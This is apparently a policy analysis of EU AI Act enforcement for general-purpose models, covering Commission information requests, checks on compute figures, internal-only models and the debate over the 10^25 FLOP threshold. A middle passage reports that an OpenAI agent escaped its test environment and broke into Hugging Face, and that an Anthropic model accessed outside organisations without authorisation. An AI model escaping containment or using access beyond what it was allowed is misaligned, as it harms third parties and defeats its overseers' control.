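Before it designates a model, the Commission needs facts that usually only the provider has. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send such a request if the panel needs the information for its own work. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

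Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using an online interface or the source code. It can do this to assess compliance when the information it received under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of models already classified as having systemic risk. Only the first ground applies to unclassified models. The AI Office therefore has to request information before it can insist on testing whether an unclassified model below 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models, and the provider can delay that test by answering fully.

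Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for missing a notification, giving false answers or refusing access, and the maximum fine is the same for each. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The AI Office also depends on tips. It has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models, according to Mätzler. An engineer who saw the logs is probably the most likely source of evidence that a company hid a large training run.

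### Checking a reported compute figure

Evaluating a model's capabilities reveals little about how much compute was used to train it. Estimates that work backwards from benchmark scores, like Epoch AI's, could expose a tenfold understatement of training compute but not a 20% one.

In their JRC study, Erben and colleagues propose estimating training compute twice, once from hardware and once from the model's architecture. This is a better check because the two estimates rely on different records. A company that wanted to understate its total would have to alter both its chip logs and its parameter and token counts, and keep them consistent.

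Suppose a provider reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP for a dense model with 140 billion parameters and 10.7 trillion training tokens. The architecture formula confirms the figure. The AI Office then asks for the hardware records and learns that the company used 12,000 H100 chips for 30 days, or 8.64 million chip-hours. What this proves depends on the chips' utilisation:

| Utilisation | Compute from the hardware formula |
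|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 30% | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 45% | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 60% | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

All four rates are within the range that the study considers typical, so the number of chips and days alone cannot establish whether the model is over the threshold. If the company's logs show a rate of 45%, the company has to explain a gap of about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Part of the gap may come from evaluations or failed runs, which do not count. It could also come from generating synthetic data that the company did not report, and including that compute would put the model over the threshold.

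Under the study's rule, the two estimates would be averaged to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the provider would have had to notify, but the guidelines let it rely on the architecture formula alone. The AI Office can use a gap like this to decide which logs to request, though the gap doesn't prove dishonesty, because honest estimates can differ by as much.

Cloud companies could help confirm the number of chips. But Article 91 covers requests to the model's provider, so the AI Office would have to get the cloud companies' records through the provider or with the cloud companies' cooperation.

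In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other organisations argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. For compute, the arithmetic is simple, and most of the work would be getting the logs and understanding which chip time counts.

### The first requests for information

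The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed them two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered these subjects:

- how they protect models and infrastructure, including against theft by people or by an AI
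- how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some providers did not receive the questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

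None of the reported questions were about how a provider had counted its compute or why it considered a model to be outside the systemic-risk group. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects companies to have checked the criteria for systemic risk themselves, but also that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. The office must therefore have a working idea of which providers those are.

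As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any designations or the official list of models with systemic risk. Without that list, outsiders cannot easily spot a provider that did not notify the Commission, or one that the AI Office has wrongly left out.

The next requests followed two incidents from the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, but the office found the documents insufficient.

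The scientific panel contributed questions to these requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to report every time a model broke out of containment, whether each breakout affected the EU, and what they had changed since. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

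### Access before general release

Virkkunen said that access to models would become mandatory, where necessary, from August 2026, according to Agence Europe. Before that, EU bodies depended on what companies offered. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported in September that ENISA had obtained Mythos 5 three months after selected partners.

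That delay matters for classification because the quality of a comparison with the most advanced models depends on how much access the evaluator has to them. ENISA's access is also separate from an Article 92 evaluation, which the AI Office conducts for its own purposes.

Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the new powers include evaluation before release. This is plausible for a model that a company is about to sell in the EU, since notification is due before training ends, but much less certain for one that the company never intends to sell.

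### Models that never leave the company

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". If the Act does not cover such models, a company could train one with far more than 10^25 FLOP without notifying anyone, as long as it kept the model internal.

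The case for exclusion rests on the definitions. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The Act excludes models still in research or development, and under recital 97 the duties apply "once" a model is on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers therefore consider testing outside the Act's scope.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines two ways around the problem. The first is to treat a company as placing a model on the market when it builds the model into an AI system it uses internally. The second is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business, but this stretches the word "supply", since a company does not normally supply something to itself.

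Recital 97 gives better support for partial coverage. It exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that other internal uses can bring a model under the Act. An internal model that writes the code for a company's commercial products, or filters what its customers see, might well be essential, but a research model under test probably isn't.

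The Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle narrows the gap further. If an internal version comes from the same large pre-training run as a model already on sale, the two count as the same model, so the provider has to assess the internal version's risks too. The hard case is a model from a new run that the company has not released in any form.

Even that model can influence the market. A company could train a parent model with 10^27 FLOP, keep it in-house and distil it into a student model using 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The student would be below the 10^25 threshold, and the parent would arguably be outside the Act. The Commission could answer that the parent was essential to the product, or that parent and student are stages of one model. Both arguments are reasonable, but no court has considered either.

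The dispute also affects which incidents the AI Office learns about. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel that advises the Commission.

The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every containment breach, apparently including those by unreleased models. It can justify asking about unreleased models more easily than classifying them, because both companies have models on the EU market and their testing practices are relevant to those models too. If the Commission fined either company for refusing to answer questions about a model it had never released, the Court of Justice could have to decide whether the Act covers such models.

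## Whether the 10^25 line should move

The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has grown every year since the legislature chose that figure, and each new model can add a notification for the AI Office to check. Experts and several governments have asked the Commission to change the figure by delegated act, but it has not changed.

### A duty without a deadline

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission accepts this duty, writing in its current answers that it "must" adjust the threshold when necessary. But it also decides when a change is necessary, and EU courts usually give it broad discretion on complex technical questions.

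It would be hard to argue that 10^25 FLOP still reflects the state of the art, because it is about 2% of the compute used in the largest known training run. But the Commission's duty to update the threshold would be difficult to enforce. Ansari points out that Article 51(3) contains no automatic formula for updating the figure. It also sets no deadline. The Parliament, the Council or a member state could call on the Commission to act and then sue it for failing to. Sweden won such a case in 2015 over criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals, but that law had set a deadline. A company would find it harder to sue, because a general threshold is not addressed to any one company.

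Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep covering that ability. If the aim is to cover only the leaders, more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because cheaper computing lets more companies reach 10^25 FLOP. This second aim better fits the article's reference to the state of the art and the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities.

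Even a quick change would take months. The Commission has to consult experts from the member states, and it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comments. The objection period then adds three to six months. If the Commission published a draft in mid-January 2027 and adopted it a month later, the new figure would apply from mid-May at the earliest. Neither the Parliament nor the Council can amend a delegated act, so an act that raised the line and added a benchmark would pass or fail as a whole.

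### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first model above 10^25 FLOP. When negotiators agreed on the Act that December, companies had announced four of the listed models: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. There were about 15 by the time the Act entered into force in August 2024. The list had 33 models in mid-2025, when the guidelines appeared.

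Outsiders knew of fewer than this at the time. Heim and Koessler counted a handful in July 2024. A regulator that relies on public information will probably also learn the true number late.

There is no equivalent count for today, as Epoch AI's page still listed 33 models in November 2026. Companies announced about two such models a month during 2024, and at that pace the total would now be close to 70. The real number is probably higher, because training at this scale has become cheaper.

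Epoch AI found the models by searching recent releases from developers with enough hardware, the top of the main leaderboards, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It counts one model per large training run and leaves out fine-tuned versions, much as the guidelines do. One model on the list, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure. Epoch AI listed them because of their performance and their developers' resources. It thought another 22 models were below the line but could not rule them out.

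The individual figures are rough too. Epoch AI considers the best records in its database accurate to within a factor of three. Of the 25 models with a compute figure, 13 could fall below 10^25 FLOP if their figures were off by that much. The growth from four models to a few dozen is much too large for such errors to explain, but the list isn't reliable enough to decide whether a particular model is over the line.

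Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how fast the total will grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, project how much computation the world will use for AI and assume that 30–40% of it goes into training models for release. They divide that share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year.

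| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | Kumar and Manning, from Epoch AI's data |
| Start of 2027 | No forecast | About 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2030 | No forecast | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a conservative to an aggressive scenario. Both forecasts cover only notable models, so they are more likely to miss models far below the frontier. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable. As 10^25 falls further behind the frontier, the forecasts for that line will increasingly be too low. On the other hand, both forecasts include models that nobody sells in the EU.

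### The case for raising it

In their JRC study, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the line to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current line covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff should cover only as many models as it can evaluate properly. They also argue that society adapts to older AI abilities, sometimes with the help of other AI models.

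They are less certain about the exact figure than the recommendation suggests, since they also write that there is no clear answer to where the line should be and that 10^25 may be reasonable for some regulatory goals. But a simple comparison supports 10^26. When negotiators agreed on the Act, the largest known training run, Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the line was a fifth of the maximum. The largest known run now is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a fifth of that is 10^26.

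A line at 10^26 FLOP fits less well with the study's other aim, picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Only two models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had an estimate above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's median forecast was 10 such models by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. If that is right, 10^26 would have been too high when the study was finished, about right for most of 2026, and too low soon afterwards. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will outgrow a tenfold increase in the line in about 17 months.

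The staffing argument has some force. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers began. That is about one person per model on the 2025 list. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the same team would have four or five models per person by the end of 2028. But providers do most of the testing themselves, and one company's safety framework can cover all its models, so the number of companies, which grows more slowly, is a better measure of the workload than the number of models. The AI Office could also choose to examine only the strongest models closely, wherever the legal line is.

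*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany have pushed for a higher line to ease the burden on their own companies. France's Mistral is the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list, with estimates of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2. Raising the line to 10^26 would release both models from the presumption. The two countries' motive doesn't make their position wrong, but Article 51(3) doesn't include the burden on local companies among its grounds, so a delegated act would need another justification.

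Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would also raise the compute limit for companies that modify a systemic-risk model whose training compute they don't know. That limit is a third of the threshold, so it would rise from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than it took to train GPT-4. The Commission would probably have to revise this part of the guidelines at the same time.

### A line that follows the frontier

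Any fixed threshold goes out of date, so Erben and colleagues, like Kumar and Manning, consider tying the threshold to the largest training run. It could, for instance, cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Kumar and Manning expect this rule to capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. The number stays steady because they assume that the spread of training compute relative to the largest run stays the same. A fixed threshold would cover a larger share of new models each year as the largest runs grow.

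This rule would currently put the line at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the figure that Erben and colleagues recommend. In December 2023 it would have put the line at 5 × 10^24, below the 10^25 that the legislature chose.

The main problem is that a company's duties would depend on what a competitor does. If a company starts training a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP when the largest known run is 5 × 10^26, the model is above the line. If a rival then announces a run of 10^27 FLOP, the line moves to 10^26 and the model falls below it, even though the model has not changed. The size of the largest run is also uncertain, and a developer that keeps its compute secret would keep the line lower for everyone. Erben and colleagues mention the overall growth trend of frontier models as a steadier basis.

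It would be more practical for the Commission to use the ratio internally and publish a fixed number from time to time. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing twice a year how many models the line captures, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient training has become. The procedure for delegated acts is too slow to adopt one after every review, but the Commission should be able to set a new figure every year or two.

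The Commission probably could not write the ratio itself into the law through a delegated act. Article 51(3) allows it to amend thresholds, but a formula that changes the threshold without further acts would deny the Parliament and the Council the chance to object to each new figure.

### The case for leaving it alone

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed line covers increasingly capable models. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2027 would then be as capable as a 2023 model trained with 1.6 × 10^26, about eight times GPT-4's total. On that assumption, every model that crosses the line in 2027 would be well ahead of GPT-4, which made legislators worry about systemic risk. If those abilities were dangerous in 2023 and society has not adapted to them, raising the line would exempt dangerous models from the presumption.

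Taken to its conclusion, this argument supports lowering the line. To keep covering the ability that took 10^25 FLOP to reach in 2023, the Commission would have to lower the figure to about 6 × 10^23 by 2027. That is close to the 10^23 criterion for counting as a general-purpose model, and it would put well over a hundred models above the line. Erben and colleagues warn that any reduction would greatly expand the rules' scope. Keeping the line at 10^25 is a compromise between a reduction that nobody could administer and an increase that would ignore efficiency gains.

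This is a serious policy argument, but it fits badly with the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which changes as the leading models improve. Covering a fixed level of danger would require a different definition, which only the legislature can provide.

A better reason for caution is that a line set too high is harder to correct than one set too low. The provider of an ordinary model caught by a low line knows it is affected and can contest the presumption, but if the line is too high, the provider of a leading model below it has no duty to notify, and the Commission has to find the model and designate it. Missing a leading model this way becomes more likely as developers reach the frontier with less training compute. Companies also plan training runs and compliance around the current figure, and frequent changes would make that harder.

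### Adding other criteria, and technological neutrality

Article 51(3) also lets the Commission supplement benchmarks and indicators, so it could raise the compute threshold and add a capability test for models below it. For example, the presumption could start at 10^26 FLOP, but a provider would also have to notify if its model took more than 10^25 FLOP and matched a reference model on a set of benchmarks. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP that trailed the leading models would then avoid the extra duties without its provider having to rebut the presumption, while a more efficient model with the same compute and leading scores would still be covered.

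The drawback is that the provider might learn only after training that it has to notify the Commission. The Commission would also first have to settle the questions about tests and reference models that the JRC benchmark proposal leaves open. This combination would also miss specialised models far below both thresholds, such as the protein model ESM3, which the Commission could cover only by designation.

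Some critics object to using compute at all. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argue that the thresholds depart from the principle that a law should not favour one technical design over another. The Act originally regulated AI systems by their use, and legislators added the rules for models, with their compute thresholds, after large general-purpose models appeared during the negotiations. The paper questions whether training compute is a sufficient, or even necessary, criterion for estimating risk, and predicts that it will become a worse one as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve. It recommends that the AI Office reconsider the role of the thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft are among the organisations that supported or contributed to the project, though the paper states that they are not responsible for its contents.

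If one company trains a model from scratch with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and another distils an equally capable one with 5 × 10^24, only the first has to notify. Raising the line to 10^26 would release the first company, but the same unequal treatment would reappear among larger models.

In the Act's defence, it uses compute only to presume high-impact capabilities, and the legal test of capability applies equally to every design. The compute count is also fairly neutral, because an operation counts the same on any chip and at any precision. The alternatives are not obviously more neutral. Language and coding tests also favour some designs, and they cannot be run on a model that does not exist yet.

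That defence works for the law as written but less well for current practice. Without an official capability test or any published designations, classification for now depends almost entirely on the number of operations, and Meyers and colleagues are right that this favours some ways of building a model over others.

### What the Commission has done so far

In July 2025, less than two weeks after the guidelines appeared, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief member states at the AI Board meeting on 18 September about its plan to update the threshold. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold together with a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52(2) of the Act already provides one, so they presumably wanted a more usable version. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

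The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, did not change the 10^25 figure, and Paul, Weiss (2026) lists no change to Article 51 or 52 in its summary of the main amendments. So although the legislature reopened the Act while governments were calling for a new threshold, it left that decision to the Commission.

An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities for secondary legislation. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on MLex's account of the note, the first priority was the procedural act on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The criteria for systemic risk had lower priority, though it was unclear whether that ruled out adopting them in 2026. Putting the threshold ahead of the criteria makes sense if the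 aim is a quick fix, since a new number is much easier to draft than a capability test. It also means that the Commission was considering the threshold without the criteria that could compensate for raising it.

By April the review had not led to a commitment. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models were likely to pass the line in the coming months. He called the issue an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market and stay predictable.

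The Commission does not appear to have published a draft delegated act since then. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated on 21 October 2026, includes a timeline of the Act's implementation up to 2028 that does not list a new threshold. The threshold was therefore still the figure negotiators agreed on in 2023 when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

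### Whether rebuttals could do the work instead

The Commission could keep the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and accept rebuttals readily. This has advantages while it is unsure where the threshold belongs. It would still receive a notification and a compute estimate for every model above 10^25 FLOP, including those that a higher threshold would miss. It could also exempt a weak model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP from the systemic-risk obligations while applying them to a strong one trained with 2 × 10^25, which no single compute threshold can do.

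But for every rebuttal, the provider must submit a file and the Commission must issue a reasoned decision. If 40 of about 70 models above the line were ordinary, the AI Office would have 40 files to review, and its limited staff is one of the main reasons for raising the line. The additional duties can also apply while a provider waits for a decision. Large companies can handle the extra work more easily than small ones, so the smaller developers whom France and Germany want to help would benefit least from the rebuttal process.

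The Act and the guidelines also make it difficult for the AI Office to accept most rebuttals, because their strict wording treats acceptance as an exception. If the office kept its decisions secret, other providers could not rely on them. If it published a clear pattern, such as accepting rebuttals for every model below 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would create a new threshold without giving the Parliament and the Council the chance to object that they would have with a delegated act.

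Rebuttals also apply only to models above the line, so they can exempt an ordinary model but can't bring in a leading one that falls below it. For a year or two, the Commission could probably deal with a handful of models just above 10^25 FLOP by accepting rebuttals readily, especially if it published short summaries of its reasons. But rebuttals are a poor substitute for a new threshold once most models above the current one are ordinary, and on Epoch AI's figures, that is probably already the case.
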